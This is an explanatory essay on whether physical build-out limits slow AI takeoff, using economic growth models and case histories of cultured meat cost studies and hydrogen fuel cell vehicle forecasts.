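# Physical Scale-Up Limits in Forecasts of AI Takeoff

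## AI takeoff and the things that have to be built

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects go from modest to overwhelming. Forecasts of its length run from about a year to several decades. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about software, and much of the rest comes from disagreement about how soon anyone could build enough chips, power plants, factories and robots. Some forecasters expect these to follow quickly once AI can do most intellectual work. Critics answer that cultured meat (animal flesh grown from cells in tanks), hydrogen fuel cells and fusion power also looked promising in calculations, then stalled when engineers tried to build them at scale.

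Most of these forecasts start from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defines it as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. The term has roughly that sense here, applied to intellectual work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead defines it as AI that performs above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, regardless of cost. The difference matters for physical growth because an AI could meet the second definition but be so expensive to run that nobody rushes to build factories for it.

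### Two feedback loops

AI companies already use AI to write code and analyze research papers. If AI came to do the whole job of AI research, each improvement would also make it a better researcher, and progress might accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI could progress rapidly by improving its own algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. A better training method is software, so a company can use it in a data center it already owns. This feedback loop can still stall because researchers find the easy improvements first, experiments use up computing power, and training a new model can take months.

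An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical output once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. No single robot would copy itself. A robot needs motors, motors need copper and magnets, and those need mines, smelters, machine tools and electricity, so the thing that has to reproduce is a large part of an industrial economy. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives a simple reason to expect this loop to turn more slowly than the software one. Once a company has trained a powerful model it can run millions of copies in parallel, whereas years would pass between the first perfect humanoid robot and the millionth. (Davidson and Hadshar, like Binder, still estimate that a fully automated system could double in about a year.)

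The two loops have different bottlenecks, which are inputs whose scarcity limits output even when other inputs are plentiful. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a contributor to a scenario of very fast takeoff, separates the two kinds, which arguments about takeoff often conflate. Limits on AI progress, chiefly computing power, slow the development of smarter AI, while limits on automation, such as factory build times and regulation, slow AI's effects on the economy. If both bind, AI gets a little smarter and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the added output helps make AI a little smarter again, in a cycle that repeats over decades. If only the limits on automation bind, the outcome is "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged."

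The slow progress of cultured meat is relevant to how fast AI could change food production, but almost irrelevant to whether AI can find better training algorithms. Chips and electric power are harder to classify because they face the usual delays of industrial products, and AI research also depends on them.

### How to measure a build-out

A techno-economic analysis is an engineering estimate of what a product would cost if made at a stated scale by a stated process. The engineer sizes the equipment for a chosen annual output, prices it along with materials, energy and labor, spreads the capital cost over the life of the plant, and divides the total annual cost by the output. The result is a cost per kilogram or per kilowatt-hour, often for a plant that nobody has built. The estimate can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, because it has to assume, for example, that a reaction will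 behave in a large tank as it does in a flask, or that the plant will run 90% of the hours in a year. Engineers learn whether such assumptions hold during scale-up, the move from a laboratory or pilot plant to commercial volume.

Forecasters often add a learning curve, the pattern in which unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

$$C(x) = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

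Here $C(x)$ is the cost of a unit once producers have made $x$ of them in total, $C_0$ is the cost at some starting total $x_0$, and $b$ sets the steepness. Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. With $b = 0.32$, that is a 20% fall, so a device that costs $100 after the first thousand units costs $80 after two thousand, $64 after four thousand, and about $11 after a million. The curve relates cost to total production rather than time, so it doesn't show when the cost will reach $11. If nobody buys the device at $100, producers won't make enough units for the cost to fall that far. The steepness also varies widely. In estimates that Davidson and Hadshar collected, halving the cost takes one to ten doublings in chemical industries and two to ten in energy industries.

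Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It is 35 years at 2% annual growth and 2.6 years at 30%. Lead time, the time from ordering a piece of equipment to receiving it, is harder to plan around when doubling times are short. If a manufacturer doubles its output every year and its machines take three years to arrive, it has to order enough machines today for eight times its present output, and someone has to finance that order before the demand exists.

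### Do forecasters neglect manufacturing?

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes this criticism using aviation as an example. After AI has done its part, engineers must still build prototypes and run thousands of hours of physical tests, and companies must set up supply chains and production lines and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Duraisamy guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds aviation back. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, would then limit the speedup to about 1.4 times, because even if 30% of a job takes no time, the other 70% takes as long as before (1/0.7 ≈ 1.4).

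There is some support for the charge in what forecasters have written. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* takes up Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that the most advanced AI systems would draw 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, where a typical power plant supplies about one. Aschenbrenner called the larger figure "surprisingly doable" because it would take only about 1,200 new gas wells. A count of wells shows that the fuel exists. It leaves open how long the turbines and transmission lines would take. Forecasters who do work on physical growth complain of neglect themselves: Davidson and Hadshar write that the dynamics of the industrial explosion have had "remarkably little attention", and Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast, asks why the topic gets about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion gets. (That figure is an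 impression, and nobody seems to have measured it.)

Some forecasts of AI takeoff do account for the things that have to be built. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, estimates how much computing power chip factories could supply by 2034 and identifies skilled labor as a constraint. Binder's calculation is based on what each American industry physically buys from the others, and it includes construction lags. Even the AI 2027 scenario considers factories, using the example of Willow Run, a plant that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the original request, the plant was producing a bomber an hour. The scenario supposes that superintelligent AI could manage a comparable conversion in one year, though *My Takeaways From AI 2027* acknowledges skepticism about this step.

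A narrower version of the criticism still holds. These forecasts estimate how fast an economy could scale up processes that already work, and are much less informative about processes that work in a laboratory but might never work in a factory. Ford already knew how to run factories, and the bomber was an existing design. Binder's tables record production methods that American companies were using in 2017.

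### Nine objections to explosive growth

The most systematic review of the objections is Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a year, about ten times the normal rate. Their case for it is that an economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers, and AI that substitutes for workers would remove that restriction. They then assessed how likely each of nine objections was to block explosive growth, using "unlikely" to mean a probability of 10–33% and "very unlikely" to mean 1–10%.

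| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or physical capital runs short | Unlikely |
| Automation arrives slowly, task by task | Unlikely |
| Developers cannot make AI do reliably what people want | Unlikely |
| Official statistics fail to register the growth | Unlikely |
| Research turns out harder than expected | Very unlikely |
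| People prefer goods and services from humans | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits intervene | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu are less confident in explosive growth than this table might suggest. They judge it "about as likely as not" this century if AGI arrives this century. If each of the five "unlikely" objections had a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the other four had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that at least one would block it would be 73%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, so the true figure is lower.

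Several of the objections are really claims about bottlenecks, and the review puts numbers on those with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which says how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarce input caps output. Suppose a fraction $f$ of tasks resists automation while the rest become unlimited. Output can then rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

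With a tenth of tasks left over and $\sigma = 0.5$, the rise is hundredfold. With a quarter left over and $\sigma = 1/3$, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, it is eightfold. If $\sigma$ is zero, so that nothing can substitute for anything else, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy's 70% again gives 1.4. The gap between Duraisamy and the growth theorists therefore depends on how much of the work AI can do and how far abundance in some tasks makes up for scarcity in others.

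Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that "unlimited" assumes enough chips can be built. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, compared with a human workforce of billions. Even with perfect software, matching that workforce would have required making many more chips.

### Fundamental limits and practical ones

The review is persuasive on fundamental limits. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times the power humanity uses, and built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million habitable square kilometers. Physical law would permit enough computation on Earth to run about 10¹⁷ human-equivalent minds. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that even with no gain in efficiency, output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran out. At 30% a year, that growth would take about 18 years.

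None of those figures measures speed. Sunlight was just as abundant in 1975, when nobody could make a cheap solar panel. Erdil and Besiroglu cannot think of a plausible way for a fundamental limit to stop growth early on, but they explicitly set aside "limitations of our engineering capabilities". They cover those practical limits under the objection about land, energy and capital, where the evidence is thinner. Part of the evidence is that growth rates rose about thirtyfold after the agricultural era before slow population growth began to hold them back. Applying a simple statistical rule to that record gives a 40% chance of meeting some new bottleneck before the next tenfold acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu lower this estimate, partly because China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would be only double a rate that has already occurred. But China was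 catching up, largely with methods that already worked elsewhere.

The other piece is a model of investment delays. If an economy would grow at rate $g_0$ with no delays, and investment takes a characteristic time of $1/\eta$ years to respond, it grows at

$$g = \eta \cdot \frac{-1 + \sqrt{1 + 4g_0/\eta}}{2}$$

When the delay equals $1/g_0$, growth falls to about 62% of its undelayed rate. An economy that would have grown at 50% a year grows at 31% with a two-year delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are the most likely, and regard the effect as small compared with their other uncertainties. That seems right for a two-year delay, but a five-year delay reduces growth to 23% under the same formula, which is below their threshold for explosive growth. The model also assumes that every dollar invested eventually becomes working capital, so it cannot represent a plant that never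 reaches its planned output.

The economist Matt Clancy raised a less tidy version of the objection in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth from AI that can do most human work at 10–20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks," such as robots that do not yet exist, scarce raw materials, and rockets that engineers have to build and blow up in order to learn. Besiroglu replied that a resource can hold back growth only if it is vital, has no good substitute, and cannot be increased tenfold even with a determined effort. He added that engineers with vast resources could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy answered that no single obstacle had to be decisive, since different obstacles would slow different industries.

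Besiroglu's test works well for rare earth metals, but it does not catch a process that fails at scale, because such a process can fail even when nothing in it is scarce. Parallel trials would help with such failures, though less where each design depends on what went wrong with the last, and Besiroglu concedes that they rule out continuous refinement. The review's six open questions include how much it would cost to build robots able to do most physical work, and whether the analysis of land and energy has missed another factor that could hold back production. The review also calls the difficulty of automating physical tasks one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth.

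### What the cases can test

The histories of cultured meat, fuel cells, fusion, solar panels and batteries can help with the practical side of forecasting AI takeoff. For each, forecasts can be compared with what companies later built, what it cost and how late it was. The records also show whether a delay came from a wrong cost estimate, a process that worked poorly in a larger vessel, a missing supplier or a shortage of buyers. Solar panels and batteries grew faster than forecast, so including them guards against treating every projection of rapid growth as naive. Because these cases are well known for how they turned out, they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new technology will stall.

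They are also poor evidence about whether AI would accelerate economic growth in general. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves mention fusion as a technology that would not produce explosive growth even if it became cheap, because cheap energy does not increase the number of workers.

Historical cases also don't show what would have happened with abundant AI labor, since human engineers did the work and money was limited. A commenter on the forum post *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* argues that superintelligence would make most or all scale-up bottlenecks irrelevant. Historical cases can't refute that, but they can help separate the years engineers spent looking for an idea, which better thinking might have saved, from the years they spent waiting for a test to finish or a plant to be built. AI could also shorten some of the waiting, with better simulations or more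 trials at once, but it would need equipment to do so.

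## Cultured meat and the cost of bioreactors

Researchers presented the first cultured beef burger in 2013. *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat* (Risner, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the cost of making the 140-gram burger at more than $270,000. Companies have since tried to bring the price down to that of ordinary meat. Before anyone had built a full-size plant, several groups of analysts estimated what one would cost to run, and their estimates ranged from $1.95 to $437,000 per kilogram of meat. A few assumptions about cells, tanks and ingredients account for most of that range, and companies have since tested some of them.

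### How companies grow meat

A company begins with a small sample of an animal's cells and develops it into a cell line, a population that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Most animal cells stop dividing after a limited number of generations and tend to cling to a surface, so the company has to find or engineer a line that does neither. It feeds the cells a growth medium, a liquid containing sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein), salts, vitamins and growth factors (proteins that signal cells to divide). Producers long got many of these ingredients from serum, taken from the blood of unborn calves. At least six companies now have approval for products grown without it, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026).

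The cells then pass through a series of larger and larger bioreactors, tanks that keep them warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) describes a design in which the last tank holds 20 cubic meters and yields two to three tonnes of cells per batch. At harvest, a centrifuge removes much of the liquid and leaves a paste suitable for nuggets or mince. A steak would also need an edible scaffold for the cells to grow on. The cost studies discussed below cover only the paste.

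### Why bigger tanks don't solve the problem

Animal cells in Humbird's model double once a day, whereas industrial microbes double every 20 minutes to three hours. Because the cells grow slowly, an expensive tank produces little meat. Slow growth also makes sterility critical, because a stray bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through 72 doublings in the time the animal cells take to double once. A single contaminant can therefore ruin a batch.

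Yeast cells have rigid walls, so yeast producers can stir hard and pump in plenty of air. Animal cells have no wall, and vigorous stirring or bubbling can kill them. Humbird therefore limits the airflow and keeps the stirring gentle enough that the smallest eddies stay about as large as a cell. Both restrictions limit how fast oxygen can dissolve.

Waste sets a tighter limit. The cells produce ammonia, which slows their growth. In a simulation with an ordinary cell line, ammonia reached the inhibiting level after two doublings, at only 7 grams of cells per liter. Humbird concluded that no ordinary line could be economical, so he assumed an engineered one that wastes far less of its food, which reached 110 grams per liter. Carbon dioxide is harder to reduce by engineering the cells, because they give off about as much of it as they take in oxygen, and only bubbling more gas through the tank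 removes it. In tanks above 20 cubic meters, carbon dioxide limits how many cells can be grown per liter, and above 50 cubic meters that loss outweighs the savings from a larger tank. Tanks for bacteria and fungi can exceed 500 cubic meters.

An operator can flush out waste by perfusion, which continuously replaces the medium while a filter holds back the cells. That raises the density to 195 grams per liter, but the largest filters Humbird found could serve a tank of only about 2 cubic meters. Disposable plastic tanks run into a size limit too. A biopharmaceutical engineer, commenting on a 2021 comparison of cost studies by the research group Rethink Priorities, suggested them as a cheap way to keep production sterile. Humbird replied that manufacturers sterilize the folded bags with gamma rays, which penetrate about 30 centimeters, so the stirrer inside has to be small and the bag can hold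 only about 2,000 liters. (The engineer answered that a large new market might pay for other methods of sterilization.)

The ingredients are expensive mainly because few people buy them at the required purity. Humbird compared prices and production volumes across amino acids and found that a tenfold larger volume went with a price about 73% lower. His formula gives a price of about $91 per kilogram for an amino acid produced at 1,000 tonnes a year, and about $25 for one produced at 10,000 tonnes. Growth factors are far more expensive, though cells need only tiny quantities of them. Risner and colleagues start from a price of $2.05 million per gram for one growth factor, FGF-2.

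### A poor record of predictions

In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan assembled 273 public predictions for Rethink Priorities. Journalists at *Mother Jones* had collected 186 of them, mostly from cultured meat companies and a handful of researchers. Dullaghan added 11 from another organization's collection and 76 he found himself. When he counted them in 2021, 84 had resolved, 9 correctly and 75 incorrectly. Another 40 were due at the end of that year and looked set to fail.

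Of the 65 resolved predictions about products reaching the market, 56 failed, all of them too optimistic. Counting the other nine as successes may be generous. Three stated only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, and another was Eat Just's announcement in December 2020 that it would sell a chicken nugget that week. The company did so at a restaurant in Singapore, for about $17 and at a loss. Almost nobody in the dataset correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead.

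Dullaghan cautions that many of the predictions were vague and that they were not a systematic sample. Companies looking for investors also had reason to promise early dates. The dataset is therefore good evidence for discounting company announcements, but weaker evidence about the forecasts of independent analysts.

Independent analysts have made bad forecasts too. Charts published in 2019 by RethinkX, a think tank unrelated to Rethink Priorities, implied that beef protein from engineered microbes would cost about $2 per kilogram by around 2023, and that the new proteins would have taken roughly 30% of part of the US beef market by then. Neither happened. RethinkX also expected the new products to be cheaper than conventional meat by 2030 and about 80% cheaper by 2035, but those dates have yet to arrive. Price curves for cultured meat look very steep if they start from the 2013 burger, but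 its cost of nearly $2 million per kilogram was for a demonstration and was never a market price.

### Three cost studies compared

Humbird, a process engineer, released his analysis in 2020 with funding from Open Philanthropy and published the journal version in 2021. Risner and colleagues worked at the University of California, Davis. The third study, *TEA of cultivated meat* (Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard, 2021), used confidential data from companies in the field. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft produced it for the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat.

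| Assumption | Humbird | Risner and colleagues | Vergeer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output | 6,800 tonnes per plant, in a market of 100,000 | 121,000 tonnes, or 1% of US beef | 10,000 tonnes per plant |
| Share of the tank filled by cells | About 11%, with a ceiling of 25% | 5%, rising to 100% | 17.5%, rising to 25% |
| Hygiene | Clean rooms | Food-grade tanks, negligible sanitation problems | Food-grade plant without clean rooms |
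| Amino acids | Purified, or from soy at $2 per kg | Included in medium at $377 per liter, falling to $0.24 | From food-grade soy in the cheaper scenarios |
| FGF-2, per gram | $69–812 | About $2 million, falling to zero | $1.3–2.3 million, then over 1,000 times less |
| Recovery of investment | 10 years at 7.5% interest | Counts only the main tanks | Under 4 years, then 30 |
| Cost per kg | $37, or $22 with soy | $437,000, falling to $1.95 | $22,421, falling to $6.43 |

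Humbird specified a process and calculated what it would cost. The other two groups began with current prices and relaxed their assumptions until the result approached the price of ordinary meat. Humbird was far more optimistic about growth factors than the other groups were in their starting cases, although he has a reputation as the pessimist.

The medium accounts for almost all of the range in Risner and colleagues' cost estimates. Dividing their annual volume of medium by annual output gives 1,157 liters per kilogram of meat in the first scenario, which at $377 a liter makes up nearly all of the $437,000 cost per kilogram. In the last scenario it is 7 liters at $0.24, or $1.70 of the $1.95 per kilogram. That scenario requires cells to double in 8 hours instead of 24, mature in one day instead of ten, and use a tenth as much glucose. The cells also have to fill the entire tank, leaving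 no room for medium. Risner and colleagues knew that this was implausible and included the scenario to show what price parity would require.

Vergeer and colleagues accidentally assumed the same full tank in the version published in February 2021, where they combined a fourfold increase in cell density with larger cells and left no space between them. Rethink Priorities' reviewers noticed the error and told CE Delft. A correction in November removed the higher density as physically impossible. It also replaced a price for soy amino acids that had come from an agricultural product. The journalist Joe Fassler had asked the online vendor about it and learned that it was organic fertilizer. The final cost rose only from $5.66 to $6.43, so these errors mattered less than the larger assumptions. In the corrected version, cheaper proteins in the medium reduce the cost from $116 to $18, and the assumption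 that investors will wait 30 years for their money reduces it to $8. *Entomoculture*, a cost study of cultured insect cells, points out that the proprietary data make the analysis impossible to reproduce, so outsiders can't check much of it.

### A cost study is a conditional estimate

Each of these figures estimates what a plant's meat would cost if the plant had certain tanks, cells and input prices. To turn that into a forecast, someone has to estimate how likely those conditions are to hold, and by when. News coverage tends to leave out the conditions. Just Food's *cell based meat could be cost competitive by 2030* reported that the cost could fall to $5.66 by 2030, though that number depended on all of CE Delft's assumptions holding at once.

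Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, criticizes pessimists on similar grounds. He was reviewing a 2022 Rethink Priorities forecast, in which a panel gave a 54% chance that sales would stay below 100,000 tonnes a year through 2051, assuming no transformative AI. For comparison, world production of conventional meat, excluding seafood, was 346 million tonnes in 2018. Manheim found the method sound but the framing misleadingly pessimistic, partly because the panel ignored luxury products. He also argues that cost studies are conditional estimates and that their high prices reflected ingredient costs at the time.

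That is clearly right about the $437,000 and $22,421 figures, but it is less convincing about Humbird. Humbird assumed a large industry with cheaper ingredients and better cells than anyone had, and still concluded that costs would probably keep cultured meat from being affordable. That is a hedged prediction, and later results can count against it.

### How one assumption changes the price

Amino acids are the largest item in Humbird's $37. His equation for cell growth implies that a kilogram of wet cells needs about 0.266 kilograms of purified amino acids. At the prices his formula gives for a 100,000-tonne industry, they average about $73 per kilogram:

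$$0.266 \times \$73 \approx \$19$$

If the plant switches to soy hydrolysate, which is soybean protein that enzymes have broken down into amino acids, the cells need somewhat more of it, 0.33 kilograms, because soy doesn't supply the amino acids in the proportions they require. At $2 per kilogram, that costs $0.67. Soy hydrolysate also has no usable glutamine and too little tyrosine, so the plant still has to buy those two in pure form, for about $2.65. The total falls from $19 to a little over $3.

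The Good Food Institute estimated in 2025 that Humbird's amino acid prices were two to ten times too high, according to The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison*, a largely AI-generated summary of published studies.

| Amino acid supply | Cost of amino acids per kg of cells | Total cost per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Purified, at Humbird's prices | $19 | $37 |
| Purified, at half those prices | $10 | $27 |
| Purified, at a tenth of those prices | $2 | $20 |
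| Soy hydrolysate | $3 | $22 |
| Free | $0 | $18 |

This assumption decides whether the paste meets Humbird's threshold of $25, which he thought would allow a supermarket price of about $50 for an occasional purchase. It can't bring the cost down to the wholesale price of ordinary meat, which Rethink Priorities puts at $2.50 to $8. Most of the remaining $18 pays for tanks, buildings and their upkeep. About $7 of it repays investors over ten years, and repaying them over 30 years at the same 7.5% interest would save only about $3. CE Delft found a much larger saving from slower repayment because it started from a payback time of under four years and charged no interest for the extra time.

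### What happened after the cost studies

The Good Food Institute's *Statement addressing TEA analyses* objected that Humbird relied on public data from drug manufacturing. Drug companies grow cells to collect the proteins the cells secrete, then discard the cells, so they had little reason to maximize cell mass. The institute added that newer processes reach densities 10 to 100 times greater than 3 million cells per milliliter. The first point is fair, but the second has less force against Humbird's model, which already assumes about 37 million cells per milliliter, or 65 million with perfusion.

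Pasitka and colleagues published the best evidence for the defenders in *Nature Food* in 2024, with funding from the company Believer Meats. They grew chicken cells at 130 million per milliliter, or about 430 grams per liter, in a medium costing $0.63 per liter. That density is well above the 258 grams per liter that Humbird had treated as the practical maximum. For large perfusion tanks, their model gives $13.75 per kilogram of pure cell mass, according to The Unjournal, and $22.27 for many small ones. (The Unjournal attributes a widely quoted price of about $6 a pound to a product that is half plant-based. But $13.75 per kilogram is itself $6.24 a pound, so it is unclear what the quoted price covers.)

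These results count against Humbird's assumptions about density and medium, and the lower estimate is well below his $25 threshold. But that estimate is still a modeled cost for a plant at a scale nobody had demonstrated.

Other companies claim even cheaper medium. Rethink Priorities found reports of 22 pence per liter from Meatly and $0.07 from Clever Carnivore, but most such figures come from the companies themselves. The cost of the meat also depends on how much medium is used. Medium at $0.63 per liter adds $4.40 per kilogram of meat if production uses 7 liters per kilogram, but almost $160 if it uses about 250 liters, the quantity in Risner's middle scenarios. In July 2026, *Microbial Hydrolysates as Amino Acid Source in Cell Culture Media* still described the cost of medium as a major challenge, chiefly because of purified amino acids.

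Equipment has become cheaper too. Vow built a 20,000-liter bioreactor, the largest in operation for cultured meat, for under $1 million. Humbird had estimated that an installed tank of that size would cost $1.5 million. If the two figures cover the same things, the saving would lower his estimate of $37 per kilogram by about a dollar.

Believer Meats built a plant designed to make 12,000 tonnes a year and had approval from US regulators. Rethink Priorities reports that the company sought bankruptcy protection in December 2025, allegedly owing $34 million for the construction. The bankruptcy shows that a favorable cost study guarantees little, though it doesn't show that $13.75 was wrong, because a company can run out of money before its costs are known. Humbird had warned that lenders offer cheap capital only after the first plant succeeds, and first plants of any new kind tend to run over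 budget.

Actual output is tiny. Under Humbird's assumptions, a tank the size of Vow's would produce about 280 tonnes a year, less than a millionth of the world's meat. Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, reported at least eight approved products, more than $3 billion in total funding and claimed costs below $20 per kilogram. In June 2026, *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing* still listed a lack of validated process models and scarce cost data as constraints on industrial production.

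Cultured meat has also met political obstacles that no techno-economic analysis would have predicted. By 2026 eight US states had banned its sale, and Italy and Hungary had banned both its production and sale.

Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed* defends the technology by likening doubts about it to earlier criticism of solar energy and electric vehicles, which proved premature. Asterisk's *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?* accepts the comparison but expects slower progress, saying that competitive meat at scale may take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars. That timetable seems more consistent with the evidence than either extreme, although the comparison with solar panels is limited because producing cultured meat requires keeping cells alive.

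### What AI could speed up

In 2026 Rethink Priorities assessed how much AI could help over about five years, assuming AGI doesn't arrive in that time. The assessment drew on published work and interviews with five experts, so parts of it are informed judgment.

AI looks most useful for designing cell lines and growth media, predicting how cells will behave in larger tanks, and matching the taste of meat. A company that can afford only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments could use AI to choose the most informative ones. Gourmey, another producer, has worked with a partner to simulate bird cells so that it can test conditions without running a tank. But the researchers found few published applications, and none in which a cultured meat company used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They identify the lack of shared data as the main constraint, because companies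 keep their cell lines and recipes secret.

The researchers expect AI to help less with the cost of production plants. Meatly tested a 320-liter bioreactor that cost £12,500, when a typical price can be £250,000, and such savings seem to have come from engineers' choices of materials and sterilization methods. The researchers guess that AI could cut 6 to 12 months from an approval process that takes two and a half years. AI has no obvious way to reverse a ban, but faster approval could matter a lot to companies. When a conference panel of industry leaders had to choose between fast-track approval, a 100,000-liter bioreactor and a massive drop in the cost of medium, most chose approval.

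### Cultured meat after AGI

A forum debate in 2026 considered what would change if AGI arrived. The opening post argued that cultured meat would need five things to go right, and gave each a probability purely for illustration: 95% that AGI solves the science, 85% that manufacturing becomes affordable, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the product. Multiplied together, these give about 11%. Science and manufacturing alone would give 81%, so most of the reduction comes from regulation, political opposition and consumer acceptance.

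The main objection was that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would make these obstacles irrelevant. The commenter who raised it expected superintelligence to follow AGI quickly. They added that even AGI no better than a human expert could take over regulators' work and cause mass unemployment, so assuming that today's politics would persist is itself a strong prediction. The author replied that institutions and tastes may change slowly, and that people might insist on human decision-makers for some time. Another commenter pointed out that governments can reverse bans, so success doesn't require every condition to hold on the first attempt.

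The objection is strong on the science, because Humbird's limits apply to a particular kind of process. Chickens already grow muscle cheaply enough to sell in supermarkets, so cheap muscle is physically possible. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' comparison made a more general version of this argument. A factory has to replace the chicken's lungs, gut and immune system, but better design could plausibly do that. AI could engineer cells that produce less waste, find cheaper media, or replace the stirred tank altogether.

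Testing new designs would still take time. In Vergeer and colleagues' model, 42 days pass between thawing a vial of cells and harvesting meat. Ten rounds of full-scale testing, each depending on the results of the last, would take about 14 months. Good simulations might replace some of those rounds.

Building enough tanks would probably take longer. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that supplying 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would require 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the entire pharmaceutical industry, at current productivity. If builders started with that industry's capacity and doubled it every year, they could supply 0.3% of the world's meat in about four to six years and all of it in 12 to 14. A tenfold improvement in output per tank would shorten either timeline by a little over three years.

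## Hydrogen fuel cells in cars and in data centers

Fuel-cell cars got much further than cultured meat. They work, and Toyota and Hyundai have sold them to the public for more than a decade. Carmakers and governments forecast a mass market, and the best-known cost estimates assumed one, but it never developed. Since then, companies that need electricity quickly for AI data centers have been eager to buy a different kind of fuel cell.

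### How a fuel cell makes electricity

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to make water, as a flame does, but it keeps the two gases apart so that electrons have to travel through a wire. In cars, the barrier is a thin plastic film called a proton-exchange membrane, with a platinum catalyst on each side. On the fuel side, the platinum splits hydrogen into protons and electrons:

$$\mathrm{H_2 \rightarrow 2H^+ + 2e^-}$$

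The membrane lets the protons through and blocks the electrons, which reach the other side by way of the car's motor. There they join the protons and oxygen from the air:

$$\mathrm{\tfrac{1}{2}O_2 + 2H^+ + 2e^- \rightarrow H_2O}$$

One cell produces little voltage, about 0.66 volts at full power in a design priced for the US Department of Energy (DOE) in *Fuel Cell System Cost* (Wilson, Kleen and Papageorgopoulos, 2017). Manufacturers therefore stack hundreds of cells, with metal plates between them, and add an air compressor, pumps and cooling to make a complete system.

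Solid-oxide fuel cells, the type that data centers are buying, have a ceramic barrier and run at several hundred degrees Celsius. Oxygen ions cross the barrier from the air side to the fuel side, the opposite direction from the protons in a car's cell. At that temperature, the cells don't need platinum and can run on natural gas, which the system converts to hydrogen and carbon monoxide. The system therefore still emits carbon dioxide. The ceramic also takes hours to warm up and can crack if operators heat and cool it often.

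That rules it out for most cars. *Automotive Fuel Cell Targets and Status* (Padgett and Kleen, 2020) lists a DOE target of 30 seconds to reach half power from a cold start at −20°C, and a 2025 target life of 5,000 hours. That life is ample for a car, but a data center that never shuts down would use it up in about seven months.

### Forecasts and sales

Predictions of a mass market go back to the 1990s. The table sets some of the best-known ones beside the outcomes.

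| Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DaimlerChrysler, 1999: fuel-cell cars on the market by 2004 | Small leased fleets |
| California regulators, 2014, from a survey of carmakers: about 18,500 cars in the state by the end of 2020 | About 9,000 sold in the whole United States |
| Toyota, 2015: more than 30,000 a year from around 2020 | Under 6,000 in 2021, its best year |
| California's governor, 2018: 200 hydrogen stations by 2025 | Fewer than half opened |
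| Hyundai, 2018: capacity for 500,000 vehicles a year by 2030 | Sales of about 7,000 in 2025 |

Worldwide sales of hydrogen fuel cell vehicles rose 83%, from 9,500 in 2020 to 17,400 in 2021, according to Choi's *Hydrogen Car Market Doubles in Size, Half Owned by Hyundai Motor* (2022). Sales peaked at 20,704 in 2022 and fell to 12,866 in 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Global Hydrogen Vehicle Sales Decline for Second Consecutive Year* (2025). Extrapolating the 2021 growth rate would have produced a forecast of almost 200,000 vehicles for 2025.

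World sales of hydrogen fuel cell vehicles recovered to 16,011 in 2025, according to SNE Research's *Global FCEV Market Grows 24.4% YoY in 2025* (2026). Much of the recovery came from Chinese buyers rushing to register vehicles before a tax break shrank, and from regional pilot schemes that had to meet year-end quotas. Argus Media's *China, S Korea drove rebound in 2025 H2 vehicle sales* (2026) cites a Chinese research firm's finding that December registrations in China exceeded those of the other eleven months combined. In the first half of 2026, Chinese sales were 54.5% lower than a year earlier. World sales were 4,643, and South Korea accounted for 71% of them, according to SNE Research's *Global FCEV Sales Reach 4,643 Units in H1 2026, Up 13.0% YoY* (2026).

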